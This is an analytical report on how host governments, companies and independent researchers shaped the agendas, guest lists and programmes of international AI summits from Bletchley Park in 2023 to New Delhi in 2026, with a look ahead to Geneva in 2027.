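# Who shapes the agendas of international AI summits, and how independent researchers' views on risk and regulation differ from those of AI companies

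## The AI summits and how a host sets the agenda

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where heads of government, ministers, technology executives, academics and campaigners discuss the possible effects of artificial intelligence and how governments should respond. Four have taken place since November 2023, in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India, and a fifth will follow in Geneva in June 2027. The summits cannot pass laws. They produce outcome documents, which are declarations, statements and promises that no court enforces, though governments and companies act on some of them. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, credits the first summit with leading several countries to set up public institutes that test AI models.

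A common suspicion about AI summits is industry capture, in which companies steer a public process towards their own interests. Testing this means finding out who sets a summit's agenda, meaning the subjects in its programme and negotiated texts, and whether researchers outside the companies want something different from what the companies want. At the top level, the host government chooses the agenda, but how far anyone else influences that choice is much harder to see.

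### Four summits under four names

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promised the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In its introduction to the event, the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of physical, psychological or economic harms from AI. It then narrowed the meeting to a small set of harms most likely to arise at the "frontier", its word for the most capable systems. This put severe risks first, such as a terrorist using a model to build a bioweapon or humans losing control of a system. Present harms such as discrimination and misinformation had a smaller place on the programme.

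South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and digital ministers met in person on the second. The title no longer included "Safety", but the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* still listed safety first among three priorities, ahead of innovation and inclusivity.

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI in public service, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. In February 2026, New Delhi hosted the India AI Impact Summit, the first in the series in a developing country. India organised it around three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups on topics such as skills, science and access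 to computing power. Singh and colleagues describe its aim as getting AI to people whom existing technology has served badly, whereas the earlier summits had mostly focused on how to build and govern frontier models safely.

Geneva will host the AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July, La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The summit's declared theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

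The summits' label has changed from Safety to Action to Impact, reflecting a real change of emphasis. But the names are the hosts' branding, and the subjects discussed overlap more than the names suggest. Bletchley had a session on AI and social harms, and New Delhi had a working group on safe and trusted AI.

### From a theme to a signed text

The fullest public account of how a summit's agenda is set is the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), a transcript of British MPs questioning two organisers of the Bletchley summit six days after it ended. Both witnesses were defending an event they had just run, so their testimony is more reliable on the procedure than on how open it was.

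Prime Minister Sunak chose safety as the summit's subject. Matt Clifford, one of his two representatives for the summit, explained the choice by how quickly investment in AI models was growing. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time of the summit, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. The organisers expected models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment behind them, and neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do. For the same reason, the summit was organised in a hurry, and Clifford arrived in the responsible department only about nine weeks before it opened.

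On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, areas for joint research, and a showcase of AI used for good. In the same week Clifford and his fellow representative began formal talks with other countries and "some frontier AI organisations". A minister had met civil society groups the week before, and the government said the objectives built on initial consultation. But the objectives had been published by the time formal talks got going. Countries and companies could still argue about what to say under each one, which is a weaker position than arguing about what the objectives should be. The government later reported that the two-day summit had addressed these same objectives.

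The hosts also matched the guests to the subject. Ministers from 28 countries, including China, attended the first day, but the second day, Clifford told the committee, had "a separate invite list". Sunak chaired one session, without China, for like-minded countries and nine AI developers, where governments and companies agreed on testing new models for national-security risks before release. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired another for ministers from all 28 countries, who agreed to commission a scientific report. Clifford said the split was planned from early on because a conversation about intrusive security testing was never going to be appropriate with China.

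Officials negotiate a text before and during the summit. The people who prepare a summit for a leader, whom diplomats call "sherpas", do most of the negotiating in advance so that the leaders or ministers have something to endorse. According to Clifford, even the meaning of "frontier AI" was contentious at the outset at Bletchley, and the declaration had to stay fairly general. He called the result a communiqué, a public statement that does not formally bind the countries behind it.

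A host can choose the guests and the agenda headings, but it also wants other governments to sign the summit's statement. Any government whose signature it wants can hold out for different wording or refuse to sign. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025.

The host also writes up the meeting. As chair of the summit, the UK government published *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries of the first day's roundtables, after discussion with the people who chaired them.

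### What the host controls

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo led from the University of Oxford shortly before the Paris summit, describes the summits as an improvised arrangement. They have no secretariat (a permanent office that would keep records and track promises between meetings), no membership rules and no agreed way of choosing the next host, whereas the G7, also an informal club of governments, passes its presidency round its members in a fixed order. Each AI summit's host has settled the guest list and the agenda, and the main focus of each summit "has largely followed the host country's national priorities". The memo's lead authors had held a workshop with people who organised the earlier summits, so this is close to an insiders' description.

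They see both benefits and drawbacks in letting the host set the agenda. A head of government who can shape a summit to suit the country's interests has a reason to put personal prestige behind it, which helps negotiators extract promises. But subjects can change from one year to the next, and unfinished work can be dropped.

The series picks its hosts loosely. Switzerland in effect nominated itself for 2027 and worked out the handover with the sitting host. Rösti suggested the idea while in Paris for the 2025 summit, saying it would be a good way to position the country's universities and companies (Swissinfo, *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*). In June 2025 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, said it intended to host. *AI Summit 2027* confirmed the offer in January 2026 and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, where the Swiss president announced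 in February that Geneva would be next. Swissinfo reported from the same session that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

Little obliges a host country to follow earlier summits. A member of the committee asked Clifford whether the Korean and French meetings would stay focused on safety. "It will be for the hosts," he answered, adding that both countries had accepted on the basis that this was the AI safety summit. His colleague Emran Mian, a senior official, thought Britain had set "a lot of the tram lines" by going first. Seoul mostly followed the course Britain had set, but by July 2024, in a podcast interview on Audioboom (2024), the French organiser was already calling hers the AI Action Summit and promising to go beyond "commitments".

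The Seoul summit brought together the same governments as Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, but its agenda added innovation and inclusivity. Since no new governments had joined, the new co-host could explain the change. This is only one case, however, and the wider debate about AI had also moved on in the six months between the summits.

Hosts can choose to share their power over the agenda. France drew on a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, and more than 800 people took part in its preparatory "contact groups" from the summer of 2024. No rule requires later hosts to create such groups.

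For the Geneva summit, the host was again the first to set the direction. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a press release of 12 August, Switzerland's Federal Council named the theme and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. It put Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle-physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of carrying them out. The Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Hosts rarely address sponsors' influence. Checking the promise will require comparing a list of sponsors with the finished programme.

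### The envoys

An envoy with a small team works between the leader who picks the theme and the officials who negotiate the wording. Britain appointed two envoys, Clifford and Jonathan Black, who took up the job in August 2023. Clifford was then chief executive of Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people start technology companies, and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of research. The UK government called him one of the only people from the private sector to hold this kind of diplomatic role in its announcement, *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. Black was a civil servant on leave as a fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. He had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20 and a deputy national security adviser.

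Clifford left the post within days of the hearing. When an MP asked why he was not joining the government's new AI Safety Institute, he said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He later returned to government as the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. According to Government Technology's *Matt Clifford appointed AI Opportunities Adviser*, the job covers growth of the British AI sector and adoption of AI across the economy.

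Anne Bouverot was President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the Paris summit. She has a doctorate in computer science and spent about twenty years at the telecoms company Orange. She then ran the GSMA, the global mobile operators' association, and later Morpho, a digital identity company. Her World Economic Forum biography, *Anne Bouverot*, adds that she chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading French university, and advises public and private technology companies. In 2024 she and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired the commission behind France's national AI strategy report. She was still Macron's special envoy for AI in 2026, according to the Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*.

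Clifford and Bouverot both came from the technology business, but the summits they prepared had markedly different agendas. One focused on severe risks and the other on public service, work and culture. Two cases can't prove much, but the difference fits the governments that appointed them better than it fits their employment histories. At the hearing, Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that the testing agreement put the burden on a few very large developers and spared small firms. That answers the worry about small firms, but not the question of how much influence the large developers had over the terms.

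### Who counts as independent

An AI company is a firm that develops or sells AI systems. Frontier companies are the few that build the most capable systems. An independent researcher studies AI or its effects and does not work for an AI company. Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions, charities and think tanks.

People and institutions often cross between these groups. The Oxford memo has 30 authors, most of them at universities and research institutes, but two work for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one of those two is among the main co-authors. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the government research team that became the AI Safety Institute, recruited from both universities and industry. When Mian described the outside bodies his department had met before Bletchley, he named the Royal Society and the British Academy,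 which are learned academies, alongside techUK, a trade association for technology firms.

For the scientific report that came out of Bletchley, Clifford said, Britain asked each country to nominate experts without "big commercial interests". That rule is stricter than one based on who pays someone's salary, since it could exclude a professor with a large stake in a start-up. People applying it could disagree about whether it excludes a university researcher whose laboratory runs on a company grant.

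### Four kinds of influence

Velasco and colleagues distinguish levels of involvement for countries, ranging from attending and observing, to contributing to the discussion, to directly negotiating the final agreement. The same levels can be applied to companies and researchers, with another added for choosing the subjects to be discussed.

Attendance is weak evidence of influence over a summit's agenda. A guest list shows only that someone was invited and perhaps had a chance to talk informally with a minister.

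Speaking matters more, but how much depends on who set the question. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a limited number of participants at the leaders' session were to report on how they were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley. A chief executive who gives such a report has a prominent slot but is using it to answer the host's question.

The people who help choose a summit's subjects do so months earlier and mostly out of sight, but their influence is sometimes visible. The Taskforce's researchers opened each of the Bletchley roundtables with a presentation of their own work, including a demonstration that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Mian told the committee that this material helped "to drive the conversation". These government scientists, some of whom had recently come from companies, therefore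 had more say over what was discussed than most of the participants.

Helping to write the text probably matters most, and it leaves the fewest traces. When asked which points had been hardest to agree on, Clifford named open-source models, the breadth of the word "safety" and the concentration of AI development in a few countries, but he declined to discuss the negotiations or what anyone had said in closed sessions. Companies do negotiate some documents line by line. Three leading laboratories were then negotiating agreements with the British government on access to their models, which Clifford called "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets involved. Those agreements were separate from the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments signed, but the list of signatories doesn't show who suggested its wording.

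## Which organisations were invited, according to official guest lists

The British government published a list of participating organisations for each of the first two summits. The Bletchley list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries: 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and related bodies, 27 governments (excluding the British hosts) and 7 multilateral organisations such as UNESCO. The Seoul list is less than half as long, with 9 academic and civil society bodies, 18 companies and industry bodies, 20 governments (including both hosts) and 3 multilateral organisations.

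Both lists name the organisations that took part but not those that declined an invitation, so an organisation missing from them may still have been invited.

### Bletchley and Seoul compared

Excluding governments and multilateral organisations, academic and civil society bodies made up 53% of the guests at Bletchley (46 of 86) and 33% at Seoul (9 of 27). The rest were companies.

The Seoul summit was smaller than Bletchley. The number of industry entries on the guest list fell by just over half, and the number of academic and civil society entries fell by four-fifths. As a share of all participants, including the hosts, industry hardly changed, at 33% for Bletchley and 36% for Seoul. The academic and civil society share fell from 38% to 18%, while the government share rose from 23% to 40%.

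Companies were also much more likely to return. Of the 18 industry entries at Seoul, 15 had been at Bletchley under some category, counting Amazon and its cloud division as one guest. Only six of Bletchley's 46 academic and civil society bodies were listed in that category again at Seoul: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The other three guests in that category were two South Korean universities and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public testing of AI systems.

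The organisations that were at Bletchley but are not on the Seoul list had very different concerns. They include the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work mainly on present harms, and the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, which work on severe risks. So the shorter list doesn't look like an attempt to favour one view of AI risk.

*Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024), published by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research charity, is consistent with these numbers. It describes companies sending legal representatives instead of chief executives, and civil society having very little representation. The account is second-hand, since Mia Leslie was reporting on a panel discussion in London. Many of the panellists nevertheless liked the change in the agenda. They thought that moving the focus away from "safety" had made room for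 known harms as well as existential risks.

Seoul's guest list included far fewer academic and civil society organisations than Bletchley's, and they made up a smaller share of it, but Seoul's agenda was broader and moved towards what many campaigners had wanted. Two summits are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that inviting more of these organisations is not enough to broaden what a summit discusses. The UK government had published its objectives for Bletchley eight weeks before it published the guest list.

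### Organisations that could go in either column

The shares also depend on how British officials sorted the guests. Their industry group for Bletchley included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. It also included the Omidyar Group, which brings together the charitable and business ventures of eBay's founder. But the officials put Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, with academia and civil society.

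The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre that belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, was listed under academia and civil society at Bletchley and under industry at Seoul six months later. It had released its own language models before both summits.

Other entries in Bletchley's academic and civil society column make that group look larger than it was. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, an AI company with its own entry under industry. A group of large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Two more entries are public bodies. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is part of the African Union system, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency is the state research funder that Clifford chaired at the time. He gave up the chair in September 2026 after taking a job at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *King Charles's AI guest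 list, and what it is not for* (2026).

The table gives the academic and civil society share of non-governmental guests under several ways of sorting these cases.

| Treatment of the doubtful cases | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 46 of 86 (53%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Apollo Research, EleutherAI and the Omidyar Group moved out of industry | 49 of 86 (57%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Technology Innovation Institute counted as academic at both summits | 46 of 86 (53%) | 10 of 27 (37%) |
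| Technology Innovation Institute counted as industry at both summits | 45 of 86 (52%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Cohere for AI and the Partnership on AI counted as industry; the two public bodies left out | 41 of 84 (49%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The fall between the summits holds under all of these choices. Even the lowest figure for Bletchley is 12 percentage points above the highest for Seoul. The claim that academics and civil society were in the majority at Bletchley is weaker, because treating five organisations differently would reverse it. Seoul's percentages are also more sensitive to classification than Bletchley's, since moving one organisation changes the share by almost four points.

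Some organisations appear more than once. Google and Google DeepMind are listed separately for Bletchley and jointly for Seoul. Stanford University has two entries for Bletchley, and the University of Oxford has three if its Internet Institute and Blavatnik School of Government are counted as part of it. Merging these entries gives 43 of 82, or 52%, which is close to the share before merging.

A bigger problem for comparing researchers with companies is that "academia and civil society" is a broad category. About half of Bletchley's 46 entries are universities, research institutes and learned academies. The rest are mostly think tanks, funders and campaign groups. An entry such as "University of Birmingham" doesn't show whether the guest was a computer scientist or a lawyer, or which risks they worried about.

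### Why Bletchley was small, and who objected

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported what Clifford said on social media while he was drawing up the invitations to the Bletchley summit. He said that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations". Many start-ups and investors had asked to come, but he said that the only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models". He said that the purpose was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might have dangerous capabilities, and denied that it was to shut out smaller competitors.

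There is a good case for a small meeting, because ministers can question chief executives more closely, and a government worried about a few developers has reason to make sure those developers come. But the published list doesn't fit Clifford's description very well. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry guests. They included Darktrace, a British cybersecurity company, and Helsing, a German defence start-up, neither of which was among the developers of the most powerful general models. The organisers must also have used other criteria, which they don't seem to have published.

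Of the 40 industry guests, 20 had their headquarters in the United States, roughly as expected for a summit about frontier AI, since most of the leading developers were American. UKTN classed 18 of the 34 technology companies as larger, established firms and the other 16 as start-ups or growing young companies, though mostly the older and larger ones.

On 23 October 2023, nine days before the summit, Byline Times (2023) complained that there was no clear information about who would attend. The government published the guest list on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, which left critics no time to argue for changes.

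The best-known objection came one day earlier, in an open letter to Rishi Sunak signed by more than 100 organisations and individuals. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn's press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists signatories including Amnesty International, Privacy International and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The signatories wrote that "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit".

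The signatories objected to both the guests and the subject. They called the summit a closed-door event that paid too much attention to remote existential risks from frontier systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted it to address harms that people already faced, such as algorithms firing workers or unfairly profiling loan applicants, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, and that the people exposed to those harms needed an equal seat at the table.

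The guest list supports part of this criticism. It includes no trade unions, although the signatories saw work as one of the areas of most immediate harm, and it omits Amnesty and Privacy International. It gives less support to the charge that large technology companies dominated the summit, since a third of the entries are industry bodies and only some of those are large companies. Those companies could still have dominated the conversation, but a list of organisations can't show whether they did.

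Some of the critics were invited themselves or worked with organisations that were, so their objections are harder to attribute to disappointment at being left out. Cantwell-Corn lists Mozilla and the AI Now Institute as signatories, and both had places at Bletchley. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, was policy co-lead of Responsible AI UK, a research programme on the guest list. He told PoliticsHome that if Sunak had been interested in serious policymaking, "I think he would have invited different people." He also conceded that the government had begun to recognise the importance of involving civil society.

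Businesses also complained. TechInformed's *Tech leaders challenge UK PM Rishi Sunak ahead of AI summit* reported several open letters that week, including calls to make room for smaller AI firms. Both small companies that wanted to sell AI tools and unions that wanted to restrict them could therefore feel shut out by a guest list built around frontier developers.

Many of those without an invitation went to side events instead. The AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November, aimed to include a wider range of people and cover topics beyond the summit's focus on frontier safety. These events let critics address an audience but did not include them in the discussions with ministers.

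### What a guest list leaves out

These lists count each organisation once, whether it is a company sending its chief executive with three advisers or a university sending one lecturer. They don't show how long anyone spoke or which meetings they could enter. That matters for Bletchley, where only nine AI developers joined Sunak's session on the second day. The lists also don't show who saw a draft of the declaration.

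The guest lists do not reliably show how many people attended. Clifford planned for about 100 attendees at Bletchley, and writers still use that figure, but the final list has 120 organisations, not counting the hosts. If each sent a different person, attendance was above the plan. However, one person can represent two organisations, and some of those listed, such as Mila and the Université de Montréal, share researchers.

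The Seoul list may be missing some governments. It includes 20, all of which had been at Bletchley, but leaves out eight of Bletchley's 28, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Yet 27 countries endorsed the statement from the Seoul ministers' meeting, and Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page on the series, also lists 27 participating countries. At least seven governments must therefore have backed the text without appearing on the official list. If the list is missing governments, it may also be missing companies and charities, so the 33% figure should be treated with some caution.

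### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit had about ten times as many participants as were planned for Bletchley. Maddyness reported in *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025) that a thousand were expected at the Grand Palais on the first day, and Alanoca and Okolo (2026) put the total at over 1,000 in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* They came from more than 100 countries, according to the summit statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website.

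The French foreign ministry describes the first day as a forum for governments, businesses, civil society, researchers, artists and journalists. Heads of state and government met separately on the second day, alongside more than 100 side events. The official programme included a much wider group of people than Bletchley's. France does not appear to have published a list of participating organisations like the British ones, so it is unclear how many of the thousand came from companies.

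The New Delhi summit was much larger again. Digital India (2026), a government programme's website, reports that about 600,000 people attended in person between 16 and 21 February, with more than 900,000 views online and delegations from over 100 countries and 20 international organisations. Alanoca and Okolo note that it was the first summit in the series not to be invitation-only.

The 600,000 figure isn't comparable with Bletchley's 100, because New Delhi combined a diplomatic summit with a large public exhibition. News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026) reports that the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at the closing press conference that the exhibition had drawn more than 500,000 visitors. Most of the 600,000 therefore probably came to see products and displays. An earlier official post, NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit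 2026*, counted just over 35,000 registrations, so either most people signed up late or the final total includes repeat visits.

The number of people who could join the leaders' and ministers' discussions would be a better comparison with the earlier summits. News On AIR (2026) reported on the opening day that ministerial delegations from more than 45 countries were due to attend. But the official attendance figures are totals that aren't broken down into companies, universities and charities, so they can't show whether independent researchers had a larger or smaller presence than at Bletchley.

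Opening the summit to the public also didn't make it equally easy for everyone to attend. Alanoca and Okolo, two researchers writing for the Brookings Institution, cite Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who complained that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson also pointed out that civil society organisations were left out of the main discussions on the day when the heads of the big technology companies attended. For the Geneva summit, Alanoca and Okolo worry about visas and the cost of staying in one of the world's most expensive cities, and they ask the organisers to support participants who couldn't otherwise attend.

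### The King's meeting at Dumfries House

On 17 September 2026, King Charles hosted a private meeting on AI, separate from the summit series, at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. A British minister and some of the companies from the summits attended, and the meeting later produced a text.

Before the meeting, The Next Web cited a Politico report that about 30 people would attend. An anonymous source had named three guests: Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia; Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. The organiser was the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs off-the-record discussions on international affairs. It had published neither an agenda nor a guest list.

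ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) reports that Huang and Hassabis attended, along with OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Anthropic also sent a representative. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the group as about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers. The reports don't name the researchers or their employers, so it is unclear whether any were independent of AI companies. Benanti would have been an independent voice, but his attendance is unconfirmed.

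In his opening speech, the King warned of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands. He called for sufficient means of control before it was too late and asked the guests to consider which principles should guide AI development. The executives made no public commitments that day.

Ditchley then continued the work in confidential discussions and published ten "Dumfries House Principles" on 4 December. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the contributors. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among them. It describes the others only as further technology companies and "leading voices from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy", without saying which academics or charities contributed, or how many.

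The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress, but they also urge caution at the frontier and call for systems that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists others on sharing the benefits and burdens fairly, creating more fulfilling work and keeping power over the technology accountable. Several of these would fit easily into the open letter that unions and rights groups sent to Sunak in 2023.

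The principles have no legal force, and Ditchley says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Hassabis welcomed this, telling reporters that he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). A text without binding rules suits companies that want to avoid them, but it also suits a constitutional monarch, who cannot make policy. Because the drafting is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies asked for this limit or the hosts had settled on it from the start.

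Ditchley had also worked on the official summits. Before the Bletchley summit, it held a preparatory discussion with the University of California, Berkeley. Chinese participants and leading AI researchers took part. The official guest list for Bletchley includes Berkeley but not Ditchley.

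## Who spoke and on what, according to summit programmes

Unlike a guest list, a summit programme shows who organised each session, who was due to speak and what the session was meant to cover. Critics have used programmes to argue that companies get far more opportunity to speak than the people who study or challenge them. The most detailed count covers the New Delhi summit.

### The 793 events in New Delhi

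The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, sorted the summit's 793 public events by organiser. Its founder director, Apar Gupta (2026), published the results in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* the day before the summit opened. Government bodies, including the national IT ministry and the IT departments of states such as Goa and Telangana, helped organise about 40% of the events. Companies and industry associations accounted for about another 35%.

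That leaves roughly 200 events for everyone else, and Gupta doesn't say how they divide between universities, charities and international bodies. Some academics may be in the government share, because he says the government side includes "aligned technical and academic institutions". A session that a ministry ran jointly with a university could also count as the government's. The figures therefore support the claim that government and business organised most of the events, but they don't give independent researchers' share.

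The foundation's total of 793 sessions is higher than the official one. The Pioneer's *AI summit showcases inclusive vision* (2026) gives more than 500 sessions and over 3,250 speakers. The foundation probably counted more than the main programme. Amber Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, writes that it also covered side events, which are meetings held around a summit but outside the sessions that leaders attend. Maya Indira Ganesh (2026), in *Dreams and Realities in Modi’s AI Impact Summit*, puts the number of side events at 300, and AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI* reports about 300 events in the run-up to the summit. Adding either figure to the 500 sessions gives about 800, close to the foundation's total.

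This is only a plausible reconstruction, because Gupta's article includes neither the list of events nor the rules for sorting them. If the reconstruction is right, more than a third of the events took place outside the main programme, and the shares at the main venue could be quite different from 40% and 35%.

The percentages also describe organisers, who are often not the speakers. Sessions averaged six or seven speakers, according to official figures, and nobody seems to have sorted the 3,250 speakers by employer. Even a full list of planned speakers would contain errors. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several panels went ahead with at least one speaker missing, and that some speakers complained of learning the time or place of their session too late. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Bill Gates both cancelled at short notice.

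Gupta also describes a "rough keyword analysis" in which words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" appeared throughout the agenda, while "accountability", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries. This comparison uses different sets of events for the two groups of words. Plenaries with presidents on stage are likely to have bland titles whatever the speakers say, so a fairer test would compare both groups across all 793 titles. Gupta adds that human rights language was sparse, but gives no numbers.

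A session's title can make it sound more or less promotional than it was. The Pioneer reports that Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, used a session with the promotional-sounding title "AI for Inclusive Economic Progress: The Public Service AI Stack" to warn that a few countries and languages dominate the models on which other AI products depend.

According to BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, an official from India's child rights commission began a session on AI and children by describing a child who had died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. He ended by announcing that the commission, which couldn't find enough volunteers for its counselling helpline, would replace them with AI.

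### How a session got onto the programme

The Government of India invited organisations worldwide to propose summit sessions at the main venue, Bharat Mandapam, between 16 and 20 February. A separate government call covered events between August 2025 and the end of January 2026. Companies, universities, charities, think tanks and governments could propose workshops, debates, hackathons or product demonstrations, and events that officials selected could carry the summit's branding.

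Because the call for events was open, the industry share partly reflects who had the staff and money to hold one. To tell whether officials favoured companies, we would need to know how many proposals each group submitted and how many were rejected. Storyboard18's *Media, entertainment and gaming sectors kept out of India AI Impact Summit*, however, reported complaints from executives in those industries that the organisers had largely excluded them.

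Events before the summit gave some organisations an earlier chance to influence it. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, held 22 of them. Its *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) said the events' conclusions would contribute to the leaders' declaration. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include both companies and rights groups, ran seven with a research centre at National Law University Delhi, four of which the government accredited.

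Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* also describes nearly a year of talks with Indian officials about including academics and civil society. The organisers believe these talks helped their conference win official status during summit week. If they are right, few small charities could win official status the same way, because few have the resources for a year of talks.

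Researchers had their own symposium on 18 February, which The Pioneer's *India hosts world’s first major AI summit* describes as the summit's main academic platform, with around 250 submissions from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Ganesh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, still thought the summit was really about policy and investment and would frustrate anyone hoping for a nuanced conversation.

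Sponsors' influence is harder to assess. Gupta calls companies and chambers of commerce both the sponsors and the "intellectual architects" of the summit, but he gives no example of a sponsor getting a session accepted or a subject dropped. Google and Amazon also sponsored the Global Network Initiative conference, where only about a tenth of the participants came from industry and the subjects included audits, discrimination and ways for people to seek redress. Companies therefore don't always dominate the programmes of events they sponsor, though their money could still discourage organisers from inviting their harshest critics.

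### The day the leaders spoke

Gupta's stronger argument is about the kinds of session on offer. The New Delhi summit had a "CEO Roundtable" and a "Leaders' Plenary", but no session of similar standing for union leaders, human rights defenders or marginalised communities. The roundtable gave chief executives access to people who could change a law or approve a data centre, whereas each of the 500 ordinary panels reached whoever chose to attend. Gupta argues that this treated companies as the equals of governments and let them negotiate possible rules directly with states.

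The Indian government had a practical reason to hold a CEO roundtable, since it wanted investment and voluntary commitments from AI companies and chief executives can promise both. That doesn't explain why the people who would be affected by the results had no equivalent session.

The leaders' day was 19 February, the fourth day of the summit. Gaurav (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit Day 4 to be invite-only*, reports that the organisers admitted only registered delegates and invitees with valid badges. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, expected about 20 heads of state and said he wanted to spare the public inconvenience from the security restrictions. He closed the exhibition for the day and extended it to the Saturday. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, gave a speech and, DW reported, posed for a group photograph with the heads of AI companies.

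Jeni Tennison runs Connected by Data, one of the campaign groups behind the 2023 open letter to Rishi Sunak. In *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* (Deccan Herald, 2026), she wrote that most attendees "were entirely excluded" on the summit's main day, from a programme with no time for dialogue or dissent. Alondra Nelson also complained that civil society was excluded that day.

But the published rule decided entry by badge, and it kept out many businesses too. GDN Online reported that closing the exhibition halls angered the companies taking part. The organisers said people with badges could attend other sessions after the opening ceremony. A small software firm probably had much the same access as a rights group, while a few very large companies had their chief executives on stage. The number of invitations sent to academics and charities would show how complete their exclusion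 was, but the organisers don't appear to have published it.

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) described strong civil society engagement on rights as "woefully absent from the start". That is close to what others reported about the leaders' day, but too sweeping for the whole week, because more than 100 civil society groups had attended the Global Network Initiative's officially recognised conference two days earlier.

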